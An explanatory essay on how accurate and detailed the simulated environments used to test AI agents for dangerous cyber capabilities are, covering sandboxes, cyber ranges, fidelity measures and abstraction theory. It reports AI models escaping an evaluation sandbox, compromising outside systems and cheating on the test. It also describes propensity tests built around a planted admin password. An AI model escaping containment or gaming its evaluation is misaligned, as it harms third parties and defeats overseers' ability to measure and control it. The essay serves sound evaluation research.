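# Accuracy and Level of Detail in Simulated Environments for Testing AI Agents

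## Simulated test environments and what is inferred from them

A simulated test environment is a stand-in for a real setting, such as a company's computer network, in which researchers let an AI system act and record what it does. Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories use such environments to judge whether a system could cause severe harm, ideally before release. An evaluator who watches a system break into a mock company wants to know whether it could break into a real one, and must infer this from the test. Whether that inference holds depends largely on the environment's accuracy, meaning how closely what it represents agrees with the real setting, and its level of detail, meaning how much it represents.

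### Agents and sandboxes

The systems under test are mostly AI agents, a term with no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. In most of the tests discussed here, the agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, called the scaffold. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output to the model, and this repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out.

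An agent that writes its own commands needs to run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, publishes an open-source testing framework called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the model stays outside the sandbox, and Inspect takes its requests and sends the commands in. The institute grades isolation separately on three axes: which tools the model may use, how hard it would be to break out onto the host machine, and how much of the network the model can reach.

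Evaluators use sandboxes both to contain an agent and to simulate the test environment, for instance the machines of a target network. The word's meaning has shifted as a result, and *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) notes that it can mean either the isolation layer or an environment in which a language model writes the responses. Isolation and realism are largely independent, so a very secure sandbox can contain an environment unlike any real one.

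### Why evaluators use stand-ins

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts a skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, regardless of how impressive the skill looks. The most direct test, such as letting an agent attack a real hospital, could itself cause severe harm.

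The law also limits where evaluators can test an agent's hacking ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines hacking as involving unauthorised access, and penetration testing as a simulated attack by authorised people or systems. The technical steps can be identical, but unauthorised access is a crime in most countries, so an evaluator needs either the owner's permission or her own network.

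Cost and repeatability matter at least as much in daily practice. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists cheap interaction at scale, controlled comparisons and reproducible benchmarks among the benefits of simulation. An evaluator can reset a simulated network and run the same attack a hundred times, or change one firewall rule and nothing else, which is hard to do on a real company's network because it keeps changing.

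Stand-ins do not remove the danger entirely. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. By OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises, and that after such failures evaluators should not try to make them do so. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), published in March, argues instead that current environments could become much more realistic without becoming significantly more dangerous, provided that evaluators choose harmless goals, confine the agent and give it little incentive to do damage. That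 may still be right for many tests, but the OpenAI incident shows how much their safety depends on the confinement.

### One test from start to finish

In 2026, RAND, an American research institute, tested whether people without security expertise could carry out cyberattacks with an AI agent's help (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*).

The *target setting* is the real situation the evaluator hopes to learn about. Here it is roughly a novice attacking unpatched systems that belong to somebody else. Every later step suffers if the evaluator doesn't specify which systems these are and who is guarding them, because there is then nothing to compare the test environment with.

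For the *environment*, the RAND team reused capture-the-flag tasks from an earlier study with human participants. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes such a task as one where the solver connects to a server and must find a string hidden there, the flag. The server is vulnerable by design, and usually nobody is monitoring it. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that defenders may also be gaining from AI, and that tests of attack alone leave this out.

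The task can be unrealistic even when the machines are authentic. Finding a string is a small part of a real intrusion. An attacker may also have to explore an unfamiliar network, carry data out and avoid detection. Ghanem remarks that much of this work is too boring for a contest between human players, but that testing a model on it can reveal a great deal about the model. Skill at the separate parts of an intrusion also does not reliably predict skill at the whole. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put them in sequence or recover from their own errors.

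For *tools and budget*, the RAND team used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a human stepped in only to deal with hung processes. RAND deliberately did little elicitation, the evaluators' term for work to get a system's best performance. That is the right choice for a claim about novices, who would not write expert prompts either, but it would be the wrong one for a claim about the most the models could do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists missing tools, conflicting prompts and unwarranted refusals among the reasons a capable agent can score badly. A low score may therefore result from the set-up rather than from a lack of ability.

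*Scoring* a capture-the-flag task is easy because a program only has to compare two strings. But a near miss scores zero, and a shortcut counts as a success. UK AISI therefore also examines the log of each run, sometimes with predetermined checkpoints, to see how far the agent got. RAND's test illustrates why this matters, because one model took advantage of progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues reasonably read this as a warning about real systems that their owners have only partly cleaned up after an attack, but it also means that the model faced an easier task than the test specified.

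The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total model fees. In the earlier study, people given eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges. This comparison is fairly secure, since both groups faced the same challenges and many flaws in those challenges would affect both. The RAND team also calls it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if not already. This broader claim depends on the challenges resembling those systems, which cannot be inferred from the score.

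### Kinds of environment

Evaluators can choose from a range of environments, which people in the field tend to picture as a ladder from artificial to real.

1. Recorded logs. The events really happened, but the agent can only read and judge them, so any consequence of its own actions is missing or imaginary.
2. Model-played tools. The agent's requests are genuine, while a language model invents the replies of the website, the database or the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the practical reason: real people are slow and expensive at the scale of an evaluation.
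3. Capture-the-flag containers. The vulnerable software really runs, in containers (lightweight isolated packages that share the host's operating-system core), but the puzzle around it is invented. Ghanem describes the usual result as a handful of containers, mostly Linux, in a flat network where every machine can see every other.
4. Emulated networks. Real operating systems and firewalls run on virtual machines, and the organisation that supposedly owns them is fictional. When such a network serves for attack and defence exercises it is a cyber range. One in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) models a technology company with seven network segments and about 20 machines, complete with planted traces of an earlier intruder. Its designers count the machines that the agent takes over completely instead of looking for a hidden string.
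5. Live systems. The system is in actual use, and only the attacker's hostile purpose is pretended. UK AISI set several frontier models on a real cloud platform, where one of them found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data. It cost less than £150 in model use.

The ladder is convenient but somewhat misleading, because it combines accuracy and level of detail with a third property, scope, meaning which parts of the real setting an environment includes. A log from a real company can be accurate to the millisecond but contain no reaction to anything the agent does. A language model can fill a mock office with hundreds of detailed emails that don't accurately represent any real office. A single container may run exactly the same software as a bank but omit the rest of the bank. Moving up a rung usually changes all three properties together, so researchers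 can't tell from a difference in scores between two rungs which property caused it. Even the top rung is limited in scope, since a weakness in one cloud platform provides little evidence about other platforms.

### Validity, capability and propensity

Validity concerns whether a score justifies a claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* separates internal validity, whether the score reflects the capability that the test is supposed to measure, from external validity, whether that capability carries over to the intended setting. A broken scoring program weakens internal validity, while the absence of a security team weakens external validity even if the test ran perfectly. Validity depends on the inference as well as the environment, so one result can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for an ambitious one. For example, in 2026 UK AISI concluded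 from tests that included simulated networks that autonomous cyber capability was advancing quickly. It added, as Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, that the evidence did not show how the models would perform against defended enterprise systems.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or how it tends to behave. In a capability evaluation, the evaluator might tell the agent to break into a system, for example, and help it try as hard as it can. In a propensity evaluation, the evaluator lets the agent choose how to act. The evaluator might assign it routine maintenance work, leave an administrator's password where the agent can find it, and see whether the agent uses it.

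A model can be able to do something without being inclined to do it, and its inclinations can change with its surroundings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which agents were more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models were as chatbots. An implausible scene may not weaken a claim about capability if the technical obstacles are accurate. But the scene is part of what an evaluator measures when testing propensity, because the agent responds to the situation as it appears.

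### Separate dimensions and the weakest link

If a single ladder is too crude, the obvious remedy is to describe an environment along several dimensions and tie each of them to a claim. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, have worked this out most fully. They use "sandbox" broadly, for the whole controlled experiment, and write it as

$$S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).$$

Here $U$ is the system under test, $E$ the model of the environment and $B$ the boundary around them. $C$ is the set of conditions the experimenter can vary, $M$ the measurements and $I$ the means of intervening, such as an emergency stop. $A$ is the evidence saved for later review, and $R$ the remaining risk. A result must therefore be stated as conditional on the sandbox, the assumptions and the scenarios that the experimenters ran. Any conclusion about deployment requires a further inference, which the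 assumptions must justify.

Singh and colleagues grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions. Some concern resemblance to the world, among them the fidelity of sensors and surroundings, timing, and the realism of networks and of physical machinery. Others concern the conduct of the experiment, including containment, reproducibility and how much the experimenters can observe. Each dimension $d$ receives a grade $e(d)$ of absent, weak, moderate or strong. For a claim $D$, the evaluator selects the set $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$ of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument, and the claim can be no better supported than the worst of them:

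$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d).$$

One of their worked cases is an agent that completes tasks on mock websites and simulated tools. Observability and reproducibility are strong. But the claim that the agent is safe to use with real accounts gets the grade "absent", however many tasks it completed, because there is no evidence about containment with real accounts. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the agent can complete tasks with the permissions it had in the sandbox.

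The rule sets a cap and does not give a probability, as Singh and colleagues state. The person making the argument must still decide which dimensions belong in $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$, which is the hardest judgement. Improving a dimension that is not the weakest does not raise the cap, which matters when the budget is limited. If network size is not the weakest dimension, an evaluator could spend a year adding machines to a network without being better able to support her claim.

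The fifteen dimensions do not show what she should have done instead. "Network realism", for example, combines a network's layout, protocols, traffic and delays into one grade, which does not distinguish a small network copied faithfully from a large one filled with guesses. Measuring the fidelity of sandboxes is still an open challenge, according to a 2026 survey of agent security that *AI Code Sandboxes* takes as its starting point. Suppose an evaluator can make only one improvement, either correcting what her environment already represents or representing more. Which would make the result more trustworthy?

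## Accuracy and level of detail defined

Simulation engineers distinguish between a model's accuracy and its level of detail. The US Department of Defense defines *fidelity* as the accuracy of a representation compared with the real world, and *resolution* as the degree of detail and precision in it. It also warns that an increase in one does not necessarily mean an increase in the other. For example, a simulation of a military campaign often treats a brigade as a single unit. A simulation that represents each battalion separately has more resolution, but it may predict the campaign less accurately if it gets the battalions' movements badly wrong.

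In a test environment for AI agents, accuracy is also called fidelity, and level of detail is also called resolution or granularity. Fidelity in this sense concerns only what the environment contains. A floor plan that shows walls but no furniture is not inaccurate for leaving out the furniture, although some omissions do amount to falsehoods.

### One network in four versions

A hypothetical company has 200 machines, 40 in each of five departments. Every machine has a local administrator account, and a technician has set the same password for that account on 20 of them, four per department. An evaluator wants to know how many machines an agent could take over once it has stolen that password. She could build any of four environments.

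| | Accurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed** | 200 virtual machines with realistic files, accounts and software. The password opens 20 of them. | The same 200 machines with the same files. The password opens 120 of them. |
| **Coarse** | Five entries, one per department. Each records 40 machines, of which the password opens 4. | Five entries, one per department. Each records 40 machines, of which the password opens 24. |

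The accurate versions both give the answer 20 and the wrong ones both give 120, so granularity makes no difference to this result.

The detailed but wrong network is the most likely to mislead people, because they tend to judge realism by appearance. A reviewer could log in to a dozen machines and read plausible emails and spreadsheets without noticing a problem. They would find the error only by comparing the rate of password reuse with figures from real companies. Meanwhile, an agent that spreads to 120 machines looks far more dangerous than it would be in the real network. The builder could just as easily make the agent look less dangerous than it would be, by giving every machine its own password because the security manual recommends it.

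The coarse but accurate version gives the right count but doesn't show which machines share the password, so it can't show whether the agent would reach the payroll server. It also has no files, so it can't test whether the agent would have found the password. It can answer fewer questions than the detailed networks, but it doesn't give a false answer to the evaluator's original question.

### Scope, precision, complexity and appearance

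Neither property determines an environment's *scope*. Even a perfect copy of the 200 machines may leave out the security team that would notice an intruder, or the supplier who has remote access. Including them widens the scope, whereas recording the software version on each existing machine increases the granularity. Making any model requires *abstraction*, which *Theoretic Interplay Between Abstraction, Resolution, and Fidelity in Model Information* (Moon and Hong, 2013) describes as selecting the essential aspects of a thing and ignoring those irrelevant to the model's purpose.

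*Precision* is how finely someone states a quantity. A password-reuse rate of 61.37% is very precise, but it is wrong if the true rate is 10%. The literature often treats precision as part of resolution, as the Department of Defense does. *Constructing a Metric for Fidelity in Model Validation* (Weeks, Jones and Key, 2022) makes resolution one of three dimensions of fidelity, along with accuracy and repeatability. It defines resolution as how finely one can determine a single variable, such as a missile's flight time to within a minute. Resolution can also mean the number of things a model represents, which is a different property, so readers have to check which meaning each work uses.

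It is easy to mistake complexity for fidelity. *A Fidelity Framework for Small Arms Combat*, by Murton, Johnston and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, grades each element of a combat simulation from 1 to 5. An element at level 1 merely exists and has a location. At level 4 it has many attributes and interactions, with a well-documented design. Only level 5 also requires verified, accurate data, but both levels count as "high fidelity". Murton and colleagues assume elsewhere that the input data are accurate, but on the scale itself an element can be rated high fidelity for its complexity before anyone has checked its accuracy, as the detailed but wrong company network could be.

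Research on training simulators also distinguishes physical fidelity, or how much a simulator looks and feels like the real equipment, from functional fidelity, or how much it responds like the real equipment. For example, a fake login page may look identical to a company's real one but accept every password, while a bare text prompt may look nothing like the real page but accept only the passwords that page would. The text prompt is the better stand-in for testing how far an agent can spread. How much resemblance a user needs is partly an empirical question, and *Simulator Fidelity*, a concept paper by Hays for the US Army Research Institute, outlines a research strategy for finding out what training requires.

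In training research, "psychological fidelity" is a widely accepted term for how well a simulation engages a human operator's cognitive functions. *A Literature Review of Simulation Fidelity for Autonomous-Vehicle Research and Development* finds that the concept does not apply to AI because it describes human cognition. This seems right for software that steers a car, but less obviously so for language-model agents, whose choices can depend on whether a scene seems plausible. These agents mostly perceive text, so for them the appearance of a scene consists of machine names, file contents and the wording of messages.

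### Whether anyone can measure fidelity

Simulation researchers agree more about what fidelity means than about how to measure it. In *Considerations For Selective-Fidelity Simulation*, Schricker, Schricker and Franceschini (2001) report that some researchers thought it could not be measured at all because reality and our representations of it are both abstract. Schricker and colleagues claimed to have a method. In 1999, the Fidelity Implementation Study Group, a working group of simulation specialists, had given a definition that allows for both views. It defined fidelity as the degree to which a model reproduces a real system's state and behaviour "in a measurable or perceivable manner" (cited in Moon and Hong).

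Part of the difficulty is that a model cannot be compared directly with reality. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (Taylor, Louis and Mocko, 2025) argues that it can only be compared with a *referent*, the best available body of knowledge about the real system. For the company network, this might be an inventory of machines and a scan of their accounts. If the inventory is out of date, an environment can match it perfectly and still be wrong. *Fidelity Evaluation Framework* confines subjective judgement to building the referent and deciding how much weight to give each part.

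Fidelity also depends on the conditions of the comparison. Taylor and colleagues give the example of the model $y = x$ for a system that follows $y = \sin x$. At $x = 0.1$ the model is off by less than 0.2%. At $x = 1$ it is off by about 19%, and further out it is useless. The model's fidelity can therefore be stated only for a given range of $x$. Likewise, a mock network may match the real one for an intruder who moves slowly but not for one who floods it with traffic.

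Weeks and colleagues show what a full measurement would involve. They run the model and the real system repeatedly under the same conditions and compare the averages and the spread of the results. Let $\bar{x}_m$ and $\bar{x}_r$ be the average results of the model and the referent. Let $s^*_m$ and $s^*_r$ be their spreads, where each $s^* = \sqrt{s^2 + \delta^2/12}$ combines the standard deviation $s$ with the width $\delta$ of the interval within which one can determine a result. The fidelity score is

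$$f = \exp\!\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}_r}{s^*_r}\right)^{2}\right]\cdot \exp\!\left[-\frac{(s^*_m - s^*_r)^2}{s^*_m\, s^*_r}\right].$$

The left factor falls as the averages diverge, and the right factor falls as the spreads diverge. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

Weeks and colleagues try the formula on an invented missile whose flight time a simulation has to predict. If the real average is 25 minutes, the simulated average is 30 and the spreads match at about 2.1 minutes, the score is 0.06. If the averages agree but the simulated results have a spread of 8 minutes instead of 3.3, it is 0.43. Oddly, a simulation that is wrong about both the average (30 instead of 25) and the spread (8 instead of 3.3) scores 0.14, more than twice as much as the one that is wrong only about the average. This is because the formula divides the error in the average by the real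 system's own spread, which is larger in this case. They acknowledge that a variable referent makes the test less strict. Scores from different referents should therefore be compared with caution.

The larger obstacle for an AI evaluation is getting the data. The missile example assumes five live firings for each set of conditions, and with so few firings, chance variation means that even a simulation that matches the real missile almost perfectly scores 0.90. An evaluator who wanted such a score for her mock company would have to let the same agent attack the real company several times, which is usually what she built the mock company to avoid. She can still compare individual features, such as the rate of password reuse or the age of the software, with surveys of real networks.

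Agreement on average results can also be a poor guide to how useful a model is. Taylor and colleagues compare two models that predict coin tosses. Model A is right half the time and model B only 20% of the time. Model A is more accurate but worthless, while anyone who knows B's record can bet against it and win 80% of the time. Similarly, a mock network whose errors have a known direction and size may be more useful than one whose errors are unknown.

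### Whether fidelity depends on the purpose

Taylor and colleagues take their ideal definition of fidelity, the inverse of the difference between reality and simulated reality, from an earlier doctoral dissertation. That definition doesn't mention a user or a purpose, but Murton and colleagues derive fidelity partly from a model's purpose. In their example of an attack on a guarded site, the explosive charge needs high fidelity, while the soldiers need only low fidelity and follow scripts, because the imagined customer is asking about combat physics and positions. The "reality" that a simulation should match may even be deliberately embellished for training.

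Weeks and colleagues separate fidelity from validity, which seems better. They define fidelity as agreement with a referent, and validity as whether that agreement suffices for an intended use over a range of conditions. Under these definitions, when the evaluator asks about the payroll server instead of how many machines the password opens, the five-entry version of the company network keeps its fidelity, and only its validity for her claim changes. If fidelity depended on purpose, the same environment would become more or less faithful whenever the question changed, and two evaluators with different questions could not compare their assessments of its fidelity.

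An evaluator can say that the rate of password reuse is six times too high without reference to a purpose, but it is harder to grade a whole environment that way. To combine the accuracy of the passwords, firewall rules and office emails into one number, she must decide how much each counts, and that depends on what she wants to find out. Calling an environment a "high-fidelity cyber range" therefore assumes a purpose without stating it. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, advises against labels such as "low", "medium" or "high" fidelity for a related reason: a single label means little until it is broken down into components such as resolution and error.

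### Moon and Hong's set-theoretic account

Moon and Hong try to prove how detail and fidelity are related. They treat a model as the set $M$ of all pieces of information that it takes in, keeps track of or puts out. The set $CS$ contains the information in the *complete scenario*, the part of the real world that the model is about. Both are subsets of a universal set $U$ of all information. The size of a set, written $|M|$ for $M$, is the number of pieces of information in it.

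They can then define the terms exactly. A model is more abstract the smaller $|M|$ is. A model $M_H$ has higher resolution than a model $M_L$ if it contains everything in $M_L$ and more:

$$M_L \subset M_H.$$

It has higher fidelity if it shares more with the complete scenario:

$$|M_L \cap CS| < |M_H \cap CS|.$$

A less abstract model is therefore not necessarily more faithful. A model with 500 pieces of information, of which 20 belong to the scenario, has lower fidelity than a model with 50 pieces that all belong to it. This agrees with the usual warning about detail. But Moon and Hong also claim, as a theorem, that a model with higher resolution always has higher fidelity, which seems to contradict the warning.

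The theorem depends on its definition of fidelity and on an assumption. Under that definition, an omission lowers fidelity because a missing piece of $CS$ reduces the overlap. If fidelity instead means how well the represented part agrees with reality, a small model can have perfect fidelity, and adding detail to it can only maintain or lower that fidelity. Much of the apparent conflict with the Department of Defense therefore comes from different definitions of "fidelity".

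Moon and Hong assume that each model behaves as realistically as its information allows. Their sets record what a model keeps track of, such as which password opens each machine, but not the rules that produce the values. They assume those rules are as good as they can be, which excludes the detailed but wrong network from the proof. They state this assumption openly, and add that two models can be completely different even if they use the same information. An evaluator who suspects that her environment is wrong therefore can't rely on the theorem for reassurance, because she is asking whether its assumption holds.

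### An error in the proof

The theorem also fails on its own terms. The proof runs

$$M_L \subset M_H \;\Rightarrow\; M_L \cap CS \subset M_H \cap CS \;\Rightarrow\; |M_L \cap CS| < |M_H \cap CS|.$$

Take a scenario with three pieces of information, $CS = \{a, b, c\}$. Let the simpler model be $M_L = \{a\}$ and the more detailed one $M_H = \{a, x\}$, where $x$ is not part of the scenario. In the company network, $x$ might be an internet-connected coffee machine that the real company does not own. $M_H$ contains $M_L$ and has something extra, so it has higher resolution. But

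$$M_L \cap CS = \{a\} = M_H \cap CS,$$

and the overlap is one piece in both cases. Resolution has increased while fidelity has stayed the same.

Which step breaks depends on how one reads the symbol $\subset$. If it means "contained in and smaller than", the error is in the first step, because the overlaps can be equal even when the models are not. If it also allows equality, the first step is sound, but the second cannot conclude that one number is strictly less than the other. What does follow, as long as the sets are finite, is

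$$|M_H \cap CS| - |M_L \cap CS| = |(M_H \setminus M_L) \cap CS| \ge 0,$$

where $M_H \setminus M_L$ is the added detail. The gain in fidelity is the number of added pieces that belong to the scenario, which may be zero. Added detail guarantees fidelity that is no lower, and it guarantees higher fidelity only if at least one of the additions is real. Moon and Hong come close to noticing this themselves, since they write that information beyond the complete scenario "will not affect the fidelity of the model".

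The repair takes two words in the theorem's statement, but a more serious problem remains, because even "no lower" is too strong a claim about false detail.

### False detail and the limits of counting

A model that contains all of $\{a, b, c\}$ and a thousand inventions is exactly as faithful as a perfect copy by Moon and Hong's measure. But an agent may act on the inventions, for example by breaking in through a coffee machine that the real company doesn't have or wasting its budget reading the machine's manual, and its score then no longer reflects the real company. In earlier work, Taylor and colleagues define fidelity as the information from reality that a model retains. Taken literally, this definition has the same gap, because an invention removes none of the retained information. They recognise the danger elsewhere, when they fit a simple curve and a much more elaborate one to the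 same noisy data and point out that the elaborate curve matches the data better but is not necessarily the likelier description of the system.

A fairer account needs at least two numbers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap CS|}{|CS|}, \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{|M \cap CS|}{|M|}.$$

Coverage is the share of the scenario that the model includes, and correctness is the share of the model that belongs to the scenario. The model $\{a\}$ has coverage 1/3 and correctness 1. Adding the coffee machine to get $\{a, x\}$ leaves coverage at 1/3 and lowers correctness to 1/2. The model $\{a, b, x\}$ has 2/3 on both, so its coverage is higher than that of $\{a\}$ but its correctness is lower. These numbers alone do not determine whether $\{a\}$ or $\{a, b, x\}$ is the better model.

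Coverage still combines granularity with scope. Adding a sixth department and recording the software version on every existing machine both produce a larger set, so both count as an increase in resolution under Moon and Hong's definition. Strictly speaking, the definition also cannot be used to compare a summary with a more detailed version. The entry "40 machines, of which the password opens 4" is not a member of a list of individual machines, so the coarse version of the company network is not a subset of the detailed one.

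*Multi-resolution modeling based on quotient space and DEVS* (Liu and Verbraeck, 2017) offers a definition that handles summaries better. It starts from an idealised model with the highest level of detail and lowers the resolution by merging elements that are equivalent for the purpose at hand. If the evaluator treats machines in the same department as equivalent, 200 machines in five departments become five classes, and the model has one element for each. Mathematicians call this set of classes a quotient set. Coarsening a model this way groups elements instead of deleting them, which is closer to what people usually mean by less detail. It also keeps granularity separate from scope, because every machine still belongs to some class. But the result depends on which differences the modeller chooses to ignore. Grouping by department would hide the 20 machines that share a password unless the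 modeller also recorded how many of them are in each group.

Another limit of counting facts is that it weights them all equally, as the four versions of the network show. Suppose a full description of the company has five facts per machine, including whether the shared password opens it, plus a machine count and a password count for each department, for a total of 1,010 facts. The detailed but wrong network has 905 of them right if the 120 machines that open in it include the real 20. The coarse but accurate version has ten. The wrong network scores far higher by overlap, though its answer to the evaluator's question is six times too high. Correctness favours the coarse version, but only by 100% to about 90%, because a count gives a machine's operating system as much weight as its password. To rank the environments sensibly, the evaluator has to know which facts would change what the agent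 achieves if she left them out or got them wrong.

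## When detail can be left out without changing the result

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, have worked out the exact conditions under which a model can treat two situations as one. They mostly wanted to save computation, since a learner finds a good strategy sooner if it can ignore differences that don't matter. An evaluator can use the same conditions to decide which details to leave out of a test environment.

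### The environment as a decision process

The conditions apply to a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts in steps. A *state* $s$ includes everything about the situation that can affect what happens next. In each state the agent chooses an *action* $a$, and the *transition probability* $P(u \mid s,a)$ is the chance that this action leads to state $u$. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is what the agent receives for the action, which in a test is the outcome the evaluator scores. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

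In a company network, the state might list the machines the agent controls and the passwords it holds, and an action might be trying a password on a machine. The evaluator might give a reward of 1 for reaching the payroll server and 0 for everything else. The next state must depend only on the current state and action, so if three failed logins lock an account, the state must include the number of failures so far.

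### Lossless coarsening

A coarsening groups states into classes and keeps track only of the class. It is lossless if any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same class meet two conditions for every action $a$:

$$r(s,a) = r(s',a), \qquad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid s',a) \ \text{ for every class } C.$$

Here $P(C \mid s,a)$ is the total chance that the action leads to some state in $C$. Each action must earn the same reward in both states and have the same chance of leading to each class, no matter which state within the class it reaches. Such a grouping is called a *bisimulation*. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to Kemeny and Snell's 1960 work on random processes without actions. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) calls it a model-irrelevance abstraction, and *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block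 MDPs* (2020) confirms that the two are the same.

Working backwards from the end of a run shows why merging these states loses nothing. With one step left, each action gives the same reward in any two merged states, so the states have the same value. With two steps left, each action gives the same immediate reward and the same chance of reaching each class, and all states in a class have the same value for the final step, so the merged states again have the same value. The argument repeats for any number of steps. Merging therefore changes neither the best achievable score nor the score of any strategy that treats merged states alike.

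The same test can compare two separate environments, which is the case evaluators care about. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* calls two environments bisimilar if they have the same structure once each is reduced to its classes. In its example, a dishwashing robot can treat two rooms as the same if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, even if the wallpaper differs.

### Fifty workstations and one password

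Suppose part of the company network consists of 50 identical workstations, which the agent can attack one at a time. A model that tracks each workstation separately has $2^{50}$ states, more than a quadrillion, because each machine is either under the agent's control or not. A model that only counts the captured machines has 51 states, from 0 to 50. If every attack on an uncaptured workstation has the same chance of success, both models give the same probabilities for how many machines the agent captures.

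The actions have to be defined as "attack a workstation I don't yet control" rather than "attack workstation 3", because otherwise the same action would do different things depending on which machines the agent already had. A related concept, the *homomorphism*, allows actions like "attack workstation 3" by letting actions be renamed along with states. *The utility of homomorphism concepts in simulation* (Zeigler, Koertje and Zanni, 2024) justifies merging components when their structure and coupling are homogeneous. The workstations must therefore be alike inside and connected to the rest of the network in the same way. A workstation with the same software but a direct link to the payroll server would not qualify.

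Now suppose that workstation 17 holds an administrator's saved password, which opens the payroll server. Two states in which the agent controls ten machines are no longer interchangeable if the agent controls workstation 17 in only one of them. The evaluator can count how many of the other 49 machines the agent controls and track workstation 17 separately, which gives $50 \times 2 = 100$ states instead of a quadrillion.

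One in 50 workstations holds the password, so the first one captured has a 2% chance of holding it. Each unsuccessful capture raises the chance for the remaining machines, so a model that keeps the single count and uses 2% for every capture is wrong after the first. An agent that picks ten machines at random has a 20% chance of getting the password, but this model gives it 18.3%. After all 50 captures the agent must have the password, but the model still gives it only a 63.6% chance.

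Davis and Zeigler's *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models* describes a simulation of a military logistics base that usually tracks only how many pieces of equipment are at each stage of readiness. Once the base comes under attack, the simulation has to represent each piece individually, because an enemy can now detect and hit particular ones.

Losslessness in this sense guarantees that the same plan gets the same result, but not that an agent will think of the same plan. A language model may immediately target a machine called "finance-07" but ignore "ws-07", even if the two are identical inside. The evaluator can still track identical machines as a count, but the agent must see something when it lists the machines on the network, and what it sees may affect its choices.

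### Losing detail and getting it wrong

Davis and Zeigler suggest a test of whether a coarse model is consistent with a detailed one. From the same detailed state, one can either run the detailed model and then summarise the result, or summarise first and then run the coarse model. If both routes end in the same summary, the detail left out of the coarse model doesn't affect the summary. When chance plays a part, one should compare averages over many runs. They also consider a stricter test, which requires recovering the final detailed state from the summary. This usually fails because summarising discards information, but a coarse model doesn't need to pass it if the evaluator only wants to know whether the agent reached the payroll server.

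This test compares two models with each other rather than with the real network, so it can't reveal an error that both contain. Among the four versions of the 200-machine company, the coarse and wrong one gives the same answer as the detailed and wrong one for the number of machines the agent can take over, and that answer is six times too high.

A lossless coarsening, which removes detail without changing the result, is exactly as accurate as the detailed model. Restoring the detail therefore can't correct a wrong probability. If an exploit works 50% of the time on the real workstations but 90% of the time in the test, the evaluator has to correct the test's success rate, whether she tracks one machine or 50.

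### The simulation lemma

Most test environments do not meet the conditions exactly. The workstations may be only nearly identical, or the evaluator may have had to guess how often an exploit works. The *simulation lemma* limits how far small errors like these can shift the final score. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh, who introduced it in 2002 to study how a learner should explore.

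The lemma concerns one strategy in two environments that have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The error in a single step is the *total variation* between the two sets of probabilities, meaning the largest difference in the chance that they assign to any event. If an exploit works 97% of the time in one environment and 95% in the other, and the agent simply fails otherwise, the total variation is 0.02. Suppose that it is never more than $e$ at any step, and that the evaluator judges a run of $H$ steps only by whether it ends in success. Then

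$$|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{test}}| \le H e,$$

where $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are the chances of success in the two environments.

This limit follows from replacing the real environment's probabilities with the test environment's one step at a time. Each replacement can change the chance of success by at most $e$, and after $H$ replacements every step comes from the test environment. The limit is less favourable when the agent collects a reward at every step. In Lobel and Parr's version for that case, the part due to transition errors grows with the square of the number of steps, because an early error can affect all later rewards.

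### Thirty-two steps

A hypothetical attack has 32 steps. All of them must succeed, the agent gets one try at each, and the steps are independent. If the chance of success is 97% per step in the real network and 95% in the test environment, the chances for the whole attack are

$$0.97^{32} \approx 37.7\%, \qquad 0.95^{32} \approx 19.4\%.$$

An error of two percentage points per step has grown to 18 points, and the success rate in the test is only about half the real one. The lemma allows a gap of up to $32 \times 0.02 = 0.64$, or 64 points.

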